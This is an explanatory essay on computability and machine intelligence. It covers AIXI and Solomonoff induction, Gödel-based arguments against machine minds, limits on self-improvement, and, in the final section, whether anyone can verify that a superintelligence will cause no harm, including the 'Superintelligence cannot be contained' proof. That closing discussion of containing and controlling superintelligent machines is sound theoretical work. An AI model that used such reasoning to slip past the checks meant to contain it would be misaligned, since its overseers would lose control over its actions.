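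For any number N, the box can determine whether there is a pair beyond N. A computer connected to it could ask about N = 1, 2, 3, ... and stop if the box ever reported no more pairs. The conjecture is true if and only if this computer runs forever. The box cannot determine whether the computer will run forever, because it decides halting only for programs that do not use the box. An ordinary proof might still settle the conjecture, and the box could help find one, but there is no guarantee that a proof exists.

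A more powerful kind of box might decide whether computers that use the first kind halt, and so settle the twin prime conjecture. But whatever the laws of physics are, it would fail for some computers that use the more powerful kind, because the diagonal argument against an ordinary halting program applies to them too.

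## AIXI, an ideal agent that no computer can run

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal agent that could learn to pursue rewards in any computable world. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter published it in 2000, and Genewein and colleagues treat it as the theoretical upper limit of machine intelligence. No Turing machine can run it, because its choices depend on what every possible program will eventually print. Real machines could still become far more intelligent than people. They would approach the ideal without reaching it, and the theory gives no estimate of how close they can get with a given amount of computation.

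### Predicting with every program

AIXI predicts by Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff introduced in 1964. The method takes every program whose output starts with the data seen so far and gives it a weight of 2^(−L), where L is the program's length in bits. The probability of each possible continuation is proportional to the total weight of the programs that output it.

Suppose the data are 010101 and only three programs fit. A 10-bit program repeats 01 forever. One 13-bit program prints 010101 and then only 1s, and another prints 010101 and then repeats 10. The weights are in the ratio 8 to 1 to 1, so the next bit is 0 with probability 80%. If a 0 appears, both 13-bit programs no longer fit the data. In the full method, infinitely many programs always remain, so the prediction never becomes completely certain.

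The total weight behind a string x is

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)),

where the sum covers the programs p whose output begins with x, and ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. As with Omega, no program in the sum is the beginning of another. The predicted probability that the bit b follows x is M(xb)/M(x).

This method learns fast. If a 1,000-bit program produces the data, the program contributes 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ to M(x) however long x becomes, so M(x) never falls below 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Each time the method gives the true next bit a probability of one half or less, M(x) falls by at least half. The method can therefore make at most 1,000 such mistakes, even if the data go on forever.

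The same bound shows that no program can calculate the predictions. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) gives a proof along these lines. If such a program existed, another program could use it to print a sequence in which every bit has a predicted probability of one half or less. The method would then be wrong at every step. But a program of finite length prints the sequence, so the bound allows only a finite number of mistakes.

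The halting problem prevents a computer from calculating M(x). As with Omega, a computer can keep a running total, here of the weights of all programs that have printed x so far. The total rises towards M(x), but the computer cannot always tell whether a program that has not yet printed x will do so later or is stuck in a loop.

### From prediction to action

AIXI uses a version of this mixture in which the programs also respond to actions. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, write its choice at step t as

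aₜ* = argmax(aₜ) Σ(oₜrₜ) … max(aₜ₊ₘ) Σ(oₜ₊ₘrₜ₊ₘ) [rₜ + … + rₜ₊ₘ] Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q)).

- The letters a, o and r stand for an action, an observation and a reward, and their subscripts give the step. The asterisk marks the chosen action.
- The number m is how many further steps AIXI looks ahead.
- Each q is a program for a universal Turing machine that reads AIXI's actions and prints observations and rewards. The last sum includes only programs that reproduce everything so far and the possible future under consideration. The length of q in bits is ℓ(q).
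- The other sums run over all possible observations and rewards at each step. "Max" takes the value of the best action at a later step, and "argmax" picks the action at step t that leads to the highest total.

Suppose AIXI can press a left or a right button, and only two programs fit its experience. The left button gives a reward of 1 under both. The right button gives 0 under a 10-bit program and 3 under a 12-bit program, and the shorter program has four times the weight of the longer one. With one press remaining, the right button has an expected reward of 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, so AIXI presses left. With ten presses remaining, it tries the right button first. There is an 80% chance that this gives nothing, in which case AIXI switches to the left button and gets 9 from the other nine presses. There is a 20% chance that it gives 3, in which case AIXI keeps pressing right and gets 30 in total. The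 average is 13.2, compared with 10 for always pressing left. AIXI therefore explores when doing so raises its expected total reward, and it needs no separate rule for exploration.

No agent earns a higher expected reward than AIXI on average over all computable worlds, if the average uses AIXI's own weights. Another agent may still do better in a particular world. AIXI may even fail to learn the best behaviour, because it doesn't explore enough to overcome the bias in its initial weights (Leike and Hutter, 2017, *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*). If the programming language gave a very short description to a world in which pressing a certain button ends all rewards, AIXI might never press the button and never discover that it was safe.

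### A score for intelligence

Shane Legg and Hutter turned this average into a measure of intelligence, which they set out in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). The Legg–Hutter score of an agent is

Υ(π) = Σ(μ) 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ).

Here π is the agent's policy, the rule that determines its next action from its history, and μ ranges over all computable environments. K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that produces μ, and V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. An environment whose shortest program is 10 bits long counts 1,024 times as much as one that needs 20 bits. AIXI has the highest possible score.

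Nobody can calculate the score exactly. To be sure that a 20-bit program is the shortest one for an environment, we would have to know that none of the shorter programs still running will ever produce the same behaviour. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) therefore estimates the score with a sample of randomly generated programs.

The weights are also open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations. The weights also depend on the choice of programming language. Translating between two universal languages adds at most a fixed number of bits to any program, and theorists often ignore this constant. But 20 extra bits reduce an environment's weight by a factor of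 about a million, which could change how two real systems rank.

### Why no program can be AIXI

Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *On the Computability of AIXI* that AIXI is not computable. They do so by constructing a world that rewards only agents that behave differently from AIXI.

1. Suppose a program A always picks the action that AIXI would pick.
2. Write a world that runs A alongside the agent. It pays 0 while the agent does what A does. Once the agent does anything else, it pays 1 at every later step.
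3. This world is a program, so it has some weight w above zero in AIXI's mixture. If AIXI is placed there, it always does what A does and earns nothing.
4. AIXI learns to predict the results of its own behaviour, so the reward it expects from continuing falls towards zero.
5. AIXI's experience fits this world perfectly, so the world's weight never falls below w. Doing something different would earn the full reward there, so it must be worth at least w. Once continuing is worth less than w, AIXI has to deviate from A, which contradicts the first step.

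This is another diagonal argument. It shows that no computable agent can be exactly AIXI, but leaves open how closely a program could imitate AIXI.

### Answers that are right in the end

Two papers from 1965 describe a weaker kind of computation that helps answer this. Gold's *Limiting recursion* considers programs that produce an endless series of guesses. Such a program solves a problem in the limit if, from some point on, every guess is the same correct answer. Hilary Putnam's *Trial and error predicates and the solution to a problem of Mostowski* similarly allows a procedure to "change its mind" any finite number of times.

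The halting problem is limit-computable because a program can guess "never stops" and correct the guess if the run ends. The guess changes at most once, though nobody can tell in general whether "never stops" is final. Busy beaver numbers are also limit-computable, because a program can run all n-state machines side by side and report the longest finished run so far.

A machine with a halting oracle can decide exactly the problems that are limit-computable. To check whether a series of guesses has settled, it queries the oracle on whether a program that searches for another change will ever stop. If it will, the machine continues the series until that change and queries the oracle again. If it won't, the current guess is the correct answer.

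The arithmetical hierarchy extends this classification to harder problems. It sorts them by how many alternating uses of "there is" and "for every" come before a check that a program can carry out.

| Level | When the answer is yes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Σ₁ | There is a k that passes the check | A program stops after k steps |
| Π₁ | Every k passes the check | A program is still running after every k steps |
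| Σ₂ | There is a j for which every k passes | A program prints nothing after step j |
| Π₂ | For every j there is a k that passes | A program prints something after every step j, however large j is |

The twin prime conjecture is that for every number there is a larger pair of twin primes, which gives it the Π₂ form. Problems in both Σₙ and Πₙ form the class Δₙ. The decidable problems make up Δ₁, and the limit-computable ones make up Δ₂. A problem in Δ₃ becomes limit-computable if the program can use a halting oracle. *Limiting Recursion and the Arithmetic Hierarchy* (Criscuolo, Minicozzi and Trautteur, 1975) showed that taking limits repeatedly reaches every higher level.

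### Where AIXI belongs

Leike and Hutter place Solomonoff induction and several ideal agents in this hierarchy. An agent is near-optimal here if its expected reward is always within a chosen margin of the best possible.

| Task | Level |
|---|---|
| Calculate M(x) | Σ₁ |
| Predict the next bit from M | Δ₂ |
| Act near-optimally in a known computable world | Δ₁ |
| Act optimally in a known computable world | Δ₂ |
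| Act as a near-optimal AIXI | Δ₂ |
| Act exactly as AIXI | Δ₃ |

The level of a number such as M(x) is the level of the question "Does it exceed a given fraction?" Estimates of M(x) can only rise, so a program can confirm a yes answer. A prediction is the ratio of two such numbers, so its estimates can rise or fall, but they eventually settle.

Exact AIXI is harder because of ties. If two actions have the same value, the estimates of their values may keep changing order, and an agent that follows the higher estimate may never settle on one action. An agent that switches only when another action looks better by a fixed margin will settle, but it gives up a little reward. Leike and Hutter regard limit computability as a minimum requirement for a useful ideal, which near-optimal AIXI meets.

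They state without qualification in their abstract that exact AIXI is not limit-computable, but the lower bound they list for it is too weak to establish this. It shows only that, with some universal machines, exact AIXI can answer halting questions, which a limit-computable agent could also do. They prove stronger bounds for optimal agents in certain specially constructed worlds. Leike and Hutter's 2015 paper also gives a stronger bound for an older definition of AIXI, again with particular universal machines.

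That older definition counts only rewards in futures that last forever. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and then ends the world, while another gives 0.01 and is followed by an endless future without rewards. The older AIXI chooses the second action. The revised definition counts every reward, so AIXI chooses the first. The revision also makes near-optimal behaviour limit-computable.

Limit computability does not make an agent practical, because the agent has to act at some point and no program can calculate in every case how long its estimates will take to settle.

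### Computable versions

Hutter's computable version of AIXI, AIXItl, considers only programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps for each decision. He proved that it performs at least as well as any agent that fits the same limits and can be proved, in a sufficiently short proof, never to overestimate its future reward. After an initial search for such proofs, each decision takes roughly t × 2ˡ steps, so increasing l by one bit doubles the time. If programs can be up to 100 bits long (less than 13 characters of text) and each takes a microsecond, one decision would take about 4 × 10¹⁶ years.

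Veness and colleagues took a more practical approach and replaced both of AIXI's computationally demanding parts. The number of possible futures grows exponentially with the number of steps ahead. With 4 actions and 16 possible combinations of observation and reward, there are about 10¹⁸ futures ten steps ahead. Their agent samples futures at random instead of searching them all, and concentrates on the actions that look promising, a technique called Monte Carlo tree search.

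It predicts using a mixture of small decision trees instead of a mixture of all programs. Each tree predicts the next bit from a limited number of recent bits. There are 458,330 trees that use at most the last five bits, but a method called context tree weighting can average over all of them by updating only six nodes for each new bit. The agent cannot represent a rule that depends on bits older than those its trees use.

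In tests published in a journal in 2011, the agent learned, without being given the rules, to play noughts and crosses, a three-card form of poker and a simplified Pac-Man in which it could see only part of its surroundings. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) called it the most powerful systematic approximation of AIXI at the time. These results are now mainly of historical interest, and Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that the theory of AIXI has not been the main driver of modern AI.

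In 2023, Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed Self-AIXI, which avoids AIXI's search through all possible futures. It predicts its own future behaviour and chooses the action with the highest predicted value. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) reports that Self-AIXI approaches AIXI's performance under suitable assumptions. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) argues that the original proof relied on unjustified assumptions. It proposes adding occasional random actions and gives a proof that the modified agent eventually comes within a chosen margin of the optimum. Either version would still be incomputable if it used a mixture of all programs.

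### Language models as approximations

Genewein and colleagues see a connection between Solomonoff induction and how developers train language models. Training reduces log-loss. If a model gives the actual next token a probability p, the loss is −log₂ p bits, so a probability of 1/8 gives a loss of three bits. The total loss for a text is essentially the length to which the model could compress it. Solomonoff's mixture would have a total loss of at most 1,000 bits on any text that a 1,000-bit program prints.

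On this view, training a huge model on internet text approximates universal compression with limited resources, and the approximation improves with scale. AIXI also plans, and a model might gain this ability from search during use or from the software that turns it into an agent. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how far these additions provide it. They list continual learning, very long tasks and robust planning among the weaknesses of today's systems, and say their case that current methods could lead to superintelligence is neither complete nor conclusive.

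The comparison gives a reason to expect better prediction to produce more general abilities, but it doesn't show how far there is left to go. A model can also have low log-loss on human text and still predict poorly in unfamiliar environments, which count towards the Legg–Hutter score.

Genewein and colleagues add that a fair comparison would give AIXI the same training data as the model. Even then, a specialised system might beat AIXI on a narrow benchmark, because AIXI's advantage is guaranteed only when the range of tasks is broad enough.

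### Worlds that contain other agents like AIXI

AIXI considers only computable worlds, but it is not computable itself, so none of its hypotheses can describe a world that contains AIXI's own workings or another AIXI. This is a serious gap in a theory of superintelligence, because several very capable systems might have to predict one another.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) extends the theory to such cases with reflective oracles, which Benya Fallenstein and colleagues introduced in 2015. A reflective oracle answers questions about what a machine will probably output, even if that machine uses the same oracle. A machine could ask about its own output and then do the opposite, but the oracle avoids the usual contradiction by answering such a question at random. If it says "0" or "1" with equal probability, the machine's opposite output is also 0 or 1 with equal probability,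 so the oracle has made no false prediction.

Agents with such an oracle can include one another among their hypotheses. The extended theory also assigns higher probability to worlds with similar agents, because describing one design and reusing it takes fewer bits than describing several. Leike, Jessica Taylor and Fallenstein showed in 2016 that some reflective oracles are limit-computable, but nobody can run the resulting agents exactly.

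### How close a computer can come

Leike and Hutter point out that an agent with a fixed lifetime has only finitely many different policies. The best one fits in a finite table, which an ordinary program can contain. So for every fixed lifetime, some computable agent acts exactly as AIXI would, just as some program prints S(n) for any particular n. AIXI's incomputability means that no program can produce the right table for every lifetime, not that every computer must fall short of AIXI by some fixed amount.

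If the agent can receive four different combinations of observation and reward at each step, such a table needs about 370 billion entries for 20 steps and about 5 × 10⁵⁹ for 100 steps. More compact programs might do nearly as well, but the theory does not show how compact they could be or how to find them.

The Legg–Hutter score is therefore a continuous scale with a maximum, and there is no reason to think people are near it. A machine could far exceed human experts and still score much lower than AIXI. But this does not mean machines will improve quickly. Genewein and colleagues note that brute-force approximations need very rapidly growing computing power for steady gains in intelligence. Progress depends on finding better methods, and AIXI's definition does little to help predict when researchers will find them.

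The ceiling also depends on the world being computable. The world can still include random events, because AIXI's mixture includes worlds with computable probabilities. AIXI would learn that a fair coin lands heads half the time, and no agent could predict the coin better. But in a world with a halting oracle, AIXI's guarantee would no longer apply, and an agent that could anticipate the oracle's answers might earn more reward.

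## Arguments that machines cannot match or outgrow human minds

The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose tried to prove from Gödel's incompleteness theorem that human minds can do something no program can. Others have used the theory of computation to argue that AI systems could never build more intelligent successors. Most of these arguments start from a real theorem, but none rules out a machine that outperforms human experts.

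### From Gödel's theorem to the mind

In *Minds, Machines and Goedel* (1961), Lucas argued that minds cannot be explained as machines. Penrose defended similar arguments in books published in 1989 and 1994. The basic version of the argument has six steps.

1. Suppose that some program prints every statement of arithmetic that human mathematicians could ever establish, and nothing else.
2. Treat the program as a formal system F, a set of axioms and rules whose theorems are the statements it prints. Mathematicians reason correctly, so F is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its negation.
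3. Gödel showed how to write a statement of arithmetic, G, that is true exactly when F does not prove G.
4. If F proved G, it could also prove that it had done so, because checking a proof is routine calculation. That would amount to proving that G is false, and F would be inconsistent. So F does not prove G, and G is true.
5. Human mathematicians can follow this reasoning, so they can establish G.
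6. But the program never prints G, which contradicts the first step. Therefore no program can match human mathematicians.

Lucas describes the argument as a game. His opponent proposes a particular machine as a model of the mind, and Lucas finds its Gödel sentence, G. If the opponent adds G as an axiom, the result is a different machine with a new Gödel sentence. Lucas also considers a machine that makes some of its choices by counting decays in a sample of radium. This machine may choose only between valid steps, so everything it proves is still a theorem of the underlying formal system F, and it still cannot prove G.

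Lucas (2003), in *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, later acknowledged that Turing's theorem is easier to prove than Gödel's and applies more directly to machines. Penrose's 1989 version of the argument used Turing's theorem. It concerns a program that tests whether computations halt and gives no answer when it cannot tell. Anyone who knows that the program is reliable can settle a case that it must leave unanswered.

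### Knowing that a system is consistent

Both versions depend on knowing that the machine is reliable. F can prove the conditional "if F is consistent, then G", because the reasoning in step 4 is ordinary arithmetic. A person who knows only this conditional therefore has no advantage over F. To establish G, the person must also establish that F is consistent, and by Gödel's second theorem F cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent.

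People cannot reliably judge whether a formal system is consistent. In 1940 the logician W. V. Quine published a new system of logic as a basis for mathematics, and two years later Barkley Rosser derived a contradiction from it. An inconsistent system proves everything, including its own Gödel sentence, which is therefore false. Anyone who had applied Lucas's method to Quine's system in 1941 would have wrongly asserted that its Gödel sentence was true.

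Lucas replies that human inconsistencies are mistakes, which people correct when they notice them, whereas an inconsistent machine would assert anything. He adds that we have to assume our own consistency to think. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* points out that having to assume something does not make it true. A machine could make the same assumption about F. If it added "F is consistent" to its axioms, it could prove G. It would then have a new Gödel sentence, but the mathematician may have one too.

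Lucas answers that a mind can always go one step further. In 1939 Turing studied what happens when someone keeps adding axioms of this kind. A program can add infinitely many of them and then continue. But no program can recognise every legitimate way of continuing, and Lucas offers no evidence that people can.

Paul Benacerraf pointed out another gap in 1967. A person needs a complete description of F to write down G. If human mathematical ability is a program, it may be too complicated for anyone to identify, so people could be machines without being able to find their own Gödel sentence. Lucas replied that other mathematicians and computers could help. Even if they helped to write G, someone would still have to establish that F was consistent.

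The argument also doesn't account for mathematicians changing their minds. The logician Hartley Rogers suggested a machine that would adopt unproved statements as axioms and drop them if they led to a contradiction. Lucas objected that it might adopt the negation of a Gödel sentence and so accept a false statement. He was right about that risk, but a program that may revise its answers can eventually settle on a consistent verdict for every statement of arithmetic, which no program can do without revisions. Some verdicts would be wrong, and nobody could tell in general which were final. Human mathematicians are fallible too. They accepted Alfred Kempe's faulty proof of the four-colour theorem for 11 years, an example the computer scientist Drew McDermott used against Penrose.

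### Penrose's second argument

In his 1994 book, Penrose tried to derive a contradiction from the supposition that a mathematician is a machine. Suppose that a formal system F captures all of her reasoning. She knows that her reasoning is sound, meaning that it leads only to truths. F is therefore sound, and so is F′, which is F plus the supposition that she is F. She concludes that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true. But she used only her own reasoning and the supposition, which is all that F′ contains, so F′ proves its own Gödel sentence. No sound system can do that, so Penrose concludes that F does not capture her reasoning.

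The philosopher David Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, finds this argument more interesting than Penrose's other one, but he rejects the premise that the mathematician knows she is sound. He argues that this belief leads to a contradiction even without assuming that she is a machine. Penrose replies to critics of this premise that only the conclusions mathematicians regard as "unassailable" have to be sound. McDermott considers that term too vague, and people can be certain and still be wrong.

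Gödel himself drew a weaker conclusion in a 1951 lecture, that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or there are mathematical problems that nobody can ever solve. In *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel’s Theorem*, Krajewski (2020) likewise argues that Gödel's theorems alone do not show that the mind is not a machine.

Even if the argument succeeded, it would not rule out superintelligence. Lucas accepted that a machine might outdo human minds in nearly all respects, and he called the question it would fail on "niggling". A system that was worse than people only at recognising its own Gödel sentence could still outperform large groups of experts on almost every task.

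### Quantum collapse in the brain

If brains could do something that no program can, they would have to use a physical process that no program can reproduce. Penrose looked for one in quantum mechanics. A quantum system can be in a superposition, a combination of several possible states, but a measurement finds it in only one of them. In standard quantum mechanics, the result is random. Penrose proposed that gravity causes superpositions to collapse by themselves after a time of about ħ/E, where E is the gravitational energy of the difference between the combined states, so superpositions of larger masses collapse sooner.

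He also proposed that the outcome is neither random nor the result of an algorithm. According to the encyclopedia article *Penrose–Lucas argument*, he thought a non-computable influence in the smallest-scale structure of spacetime selects the outcome, and that this structure contains mathematical truths.

The anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff suggested that the relevant collapses happen in microtubules, hollow protein tubes that form part of a cell's internal skeleton. In the model he and Penrose proposed in 1995 and 1996, collapses in the microtubules of many neurons produce moments of consciousness.

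Stanley Klein objected that quantum effects would be hard to find in neural activity because the brain is too warm and its proteins too flexible. Penrose concedes that neurons fire classically, which limits how quantum effects could spread across the brain. Chalmers added that it is no clearer why quantum processes should produce consciousness than why computation should.

In 2024 Sana Khan, Michael Wiest and colleagues reported that rats given a drug that stabilises microtubules took about a minute longer to lose consciousness under an anaesthetic gas. In the same year, Nathan Babcock, Philip Kurian and colleagues reported that microtubules in solution fluoresced more efficiently than the separate proteins that form them, and interpreted this as a collective quantum effect.

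The rat experiment is evidence that microtubules affect how anaesthetics work, though the drug could have delayed unconsciousness in some other way. The fluorescence experiment is evidence that some quantum effects can survive in large protein structures. Neither experiment tested whether gravity causes collapse or whether the outcomes are non-computable. A Turing machine can simulate ordinary quantum mechanics, so finding ordinary quantum effects in the brain would not show that people can do anything a program cannot.

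To support Penrose's view, researchers would need a well-tested theory in which collapse follows a non-computable rule, and evidence that the brain uses that rule to answer mathematical questions. Rucker (2020), in *A Note on the Lucas Argument*, stresses that Lucas's argument is completely separate from the question of whether the brain is a quantum computer.

### Can a program build something more powerful than itself?

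The logician Selmer Bringsjord has used the theory of computation to argue against an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design better AI systems, which design better ones still. Chalmers summarises the argument in *The Singularity*, a response to critics of his own work on the subject. Bringsjord argues that a system equivalent to a Turing machine can never create one that exceeds Turing machines, so improvements that begin with ordinary AI can never lead to an intelligence far above ours. He also holds that people exceed Turing machines, in which case ordinary AI could not even match human intelligence.

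Chalmers replies that a system's intelligence does not depend on whether it can compute more functions than a Turing machine. Mice, apes and Einstein could all be equivalent to Turing machines despite differing enormously in intelligence, and Bringsjord gives no reason to think people are near the top of the range. If people do exceed Turing machines, some natural process presumably makes this possible, and engineers might be able to use it in an artificial system. Penrose's theory, if true, would therefore limit digital computers but not necessarily every machine.

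Chalmers also doubts the claim that no program could create a hypercomputer. No program can compute a non-computable function by itself, but designing a device that does so is a different task. Any design is a finite text, so some program can print it. For example, the instructions for using a rotating black hole to test whether a program halts fit into five short steps. If physics allowed the test to work, a robot controlled by an ordinary program might be able to follow the instructions.

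In *Programmer*, an excerpt from a 2023 book chapter, the programmer Winston Ewert makes a related argument about partial halting detectors, which can determine for only some programs whether they stop. He claims that obtaining an accurate partial detector requires a more powerful one. If so, people can never build an AI system that matches them, and no AI system can build a slightly better successor. Ewert also concludes that natural selection could not have produced the human mind, and that the mind must ultimately come from a non-computational intelligence. According to Mind Matters' *AGI, the Halting Problem and the Human Mind*, Ewert, unlike Penrose, regards human thought as computational, and he considers the progress of language models consistent with his view.

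His central claim is false. A detector could run a program for a million steps, report "stops" if the program has stopped by then, and otherwise give no verdict. It would never be wrong. A second, very simple program could replace "million" with "billion" in the detector's text and print a better detector that is also never wrong. A program can also improve any reliable detector by adding a "runs forever" verdict for a case on which that detector cannot give a verdict.

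A weaker version of the claim is true. If program A prints detector B, then a program that runs A and then B can decide every case that B can, so in that sense A already had B's power. But this ignores speed. A successor that gave the same answers a thousand times faster would be a major improvement, even though it could not solve any new problems in principle.

### How far self-improvement could go

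Chaitin's number Omega, whose digits encode which programs stop, gives a more precise limit. No program much shorter than n bits can print the first n digits of Omega, so a program that can tell which programs of up to n bits stop must itself be at least about n bits long.

If a program of k bits receives no input and produces a series of ever better detectors, all of them accurate, the series can never cover all programs much longer than k bits, however long it continues. Otherwise, a program not much longer than k bits could combine the detectors and print more digits of Omega than its length allows.

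This limit is far above human level. A 56-bit string can describe any six-state Turing machine, and people have not yet settled, even with the help of computers, whether each of those machines stops. For an AI system with a trillion-bit program, the information limit would matter only for detectors that covered every program of about a trillion bits, and running time would become an obstacle much sooner.

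The limit also assumes that the system learns nothing from outside. *Don't Fear the Reaper* uses a mathematical model of a reasoning agent to argue for important limits on how far the agent can improve its predictions through self-modification alone. But an AI system could also collect data, run experiments and ask people questions. If Levin's Independence Postulate is correct, observing nature would reveal almost nothing about the digits of Omega that the system could not have calculated. Observation could still reveal which drug works or which chip design is faster, and that knowledge would help the system outperform human experts more than the digits of Omega would.

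Natural selection also draws on information from outside, because the environment determines which organisms survive and reproduce. Ewert's argument therefore gives no reason to doubt that evolution could have produced the human mind.

### Wiedermann's upper bound on human intelligence

In 2012 the computer scientist Jiří Wiedermann published another computability argument against superintelligence. He models a cognitive system as a machine that interacts with its surroundings indefinitely and changes over time. The sequence of changes need not be computable, so the machine can compute things a Turing machine cannot, much as a neural network can when given non-computable advice.

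These systems form an infinite hierarchy. Wiedermann argues that the upper bound on human-level intelligence is Σ₂, the level of the arithmetical hierarchy that includes the question of whether a program ever stops printing. He calls anything above human level superintelligence. The difficulty of some Σ₂ problems grows faster than any computable function, so he concludes that even exponential growth in computing power could not solve them or lead to superintelligence.

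An upper bound on people's abilities does not mean that they can solve the problems below it, and their slow progress on busy beaver numbers suggests that they can't. A machine could surpass them by determining whether Antihydra halts and settling many other individual cases, without finding the busy beaver number for every number of states. Even if Wiedermann is right about the hierarchy, a machine could outperform people without reaching a higher level of it.

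### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, argue that artificial general intelligence is impossible because nobody can obtain the models a computer would need to reproduce human thought. In their view, people and their surroundings are complex systems that constantly change and affect one another, and mathematics can describe them only partially and for limited purposes. They do not claim that human thought is uncomputable.

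The formal part of Landgrebe and Smith's argument concerns ergodicity. In an ergodic process, following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. They illustrate a non-ergodic process with a gamble that multiplies a player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6 each round, with equal probability. Averaged over all possible outcomes, wealth grows by 5% a round. But one win and one loss multiply wealth by 0.9, so a typical player loses about 5% a round. After 100 rounds, average wealth is about 130 times the starting amount, while a player with 50 wins and 50 losses has 0.5% of their starting wealth left.

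The usual guarantees in machine learning hold only if the data a system receives in use follow the same distribution as its training data. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life does not meet this condition because it continually produces new situations, so good results in training and testing guarantee nothing about later performance.

But a non-ergodic process can still be easy to model. A very short program can simulate the gamble, for example. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the gamble is much simpler than a real complex system, so their conclusion depends on the further claim that no model can capture how human life changes. Solomonoff induction does not require ergodicity, since its limit on mistakes holds for any computable sequence, even one that never settles into a repeating pattern. Non-ergodic data therefore do not make learning impossible in principle. A system may also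 succeed without a guarantee, and people have no such guarantee either.

### Is a model of the whole brain necessary?

One objection to Landgrebe and Smith is that the brain is a physical system, and that a powerful enough computer could simulate any physical system. Deutsch proposed a principle of this kind, with his universal quantum computer doing the simulation. Landgrebe and Smith give three replies:

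- The principle is a conjecture about physics, and nobody has proved it.
- The simulation would need the brain's equations and exact starting state, involving about 10²⁶ interacting particles, as well as the environment that continually affects them. Nobody can obtain this information.
- Even an exact simulation would reproduce only one course of events in one brain. It would not predict an open environment.

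The first two replies are reasonable, and the objection does not explain how to build anything. The third is weaker. If a simulated person received the same information as the real one, the simulation would respond in the same way. It would be no better at predicting the future, but it would not need to be better to match human performance.

A machine also does not need a model of the whole brain to match human performance. Chess engines beat grandmasters without simulating their brains. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (Rapaport, 2024), a response to Landgrebe and Smith's book, describes the aim of artificial general intelligence as a single system that can do most or all of the tasks now handled by narrow AI systems, in a coordinated way. Chalmers notes that machine learning and artificial evolution could reach human-level AI by a very different route from human intelligence,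 without anyone first understanding the mind completely.

Human ability does not seem to depend on the exact state of every particle in the brain. People with quite different brains can do the same job, and they can still do it the next day, after countless microscopic changes. Landgrebe and Smith point out that intoxication and illness can impair the whole system. This shows that some changes matter, but not that a machine has to copy every detail.

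Their own account of intelligence also suggests that acting well in an environment does not require a complete model of it. They say that the human brain can respond appropriately to non-ergodic processes without preparation, although nobody can model those processes mathematically. They would answer that computers, unlike brains, can only run models. But a program could produce good responses without fully describing either the brain or its surroundings, and they do not prove that such a program is impossible to find.

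Landgrebe and Smith predict that machines will be unable to cope with sequences absent from their training data. Taken literally, this is already false, since the Gemini-based system has proved results about six-state machines that no one had analysed before. But mathematics has fixed rules, so this success is weak evidence of how well AI systems would handle changing human circumstances.

Landgrebe and Smith also argue that benchmarks exaggerate what AI systems can do. They cite an audit in which OpenAI found serious flaws in 59.4% of 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering test, and evidence that models had seen some of the solutions in training. Leaked solutions raise scores, but some of the flawed tests rejected correct answers, which lowers scores. Landgrebe and Smith accept that faulty benchmarks do not prove general intelligence impossible, and that models still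 show measurable but more modest ability on tests designed to prevent leaks.

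## Whether anyone can check what a superintelligence will do

The halting theorem also limits how well anyone can check a machine before switching it on. No fixed method, whether a person or a machine follows it, can determine for every possible program whether it will ever do harm. But people can still prove things about particular programs, especially those designed to be easy to check. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a superintelligence must be unpredictable.

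### Rice's theorem

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that the halting problem is one of infinitely many undecidable problems of a similar kind. Rice's theorem is about properties of what a program computes, meaning which inputs it produces an output for and what those outputs are. Such a property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. The theorem states that no program can decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial property. For example, no program can determine, for every password checker, whether it accepts exactly one password.

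The proof turns any such decider into a halting decider. Take the property of doubling every number.

1. Suppose a program C decides, for every program, whether it doubles every number.
2. To find out whether a program T stops on an input x, write a program M. Given a number n, M first runs T on x, ignores the result, and then prints 2n.
3. If T stops on x, M doubles every number. If T runs forever, M never prints anything.
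4. C's verdict on M therefore reveals whether T stops on x. No program can decide this in every case, so C does not exist.

The same proof works for any property that a program lacks if it never answers. If a program that never answers has the property, M should instead imitate a program that lacks it, and C's verdict then means the opposite.

Rice's theorem does not cover properties of a program's text or of how it works. For example, anyone can count the states in a Turing machine's table.

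### A program that does harm if another program stops

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) applies this reasoning to harm. The paper assumes a precise definition of harm. In its model, a superintelligent machine runs a program R on data D about the state of the world and acts according to the output. The machine is containable if some control strategy stops it from acting when R would harm people and lets it act otherwise. Containment therefore requires deciding whether R will do harm.

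1. Suppose a program called Harm decides, for every R and D, whether running R on D harms people.
2. Take any Turing machine T and input I. Write a program that runs T on I and then carries out some harmful action.
3. Running T on I is only a calculation and harms nobody. The new program therefore does harm if and only if T stops on I.
4. Harm's verdict on the new program reveals whether T stops on I. No program can decide this in every case, so Harm does not exist.

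Even if the checker simulated the new program in isolation, it could not always determine whether a simulation that was still running would ever reach the harmful action.

The proof is correct, but it concerns all programs. To apply it to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that the machine can run any program on any input and can carry out at least one harmful action. These assumptions are not quite enough, because the proof also requires the harmful action to depend on how an arbitrary calculation turns out. For example, if a machine runs any program it receives but then always prints "finished" and does nothing else, we know that it will never carry out a harmful action.

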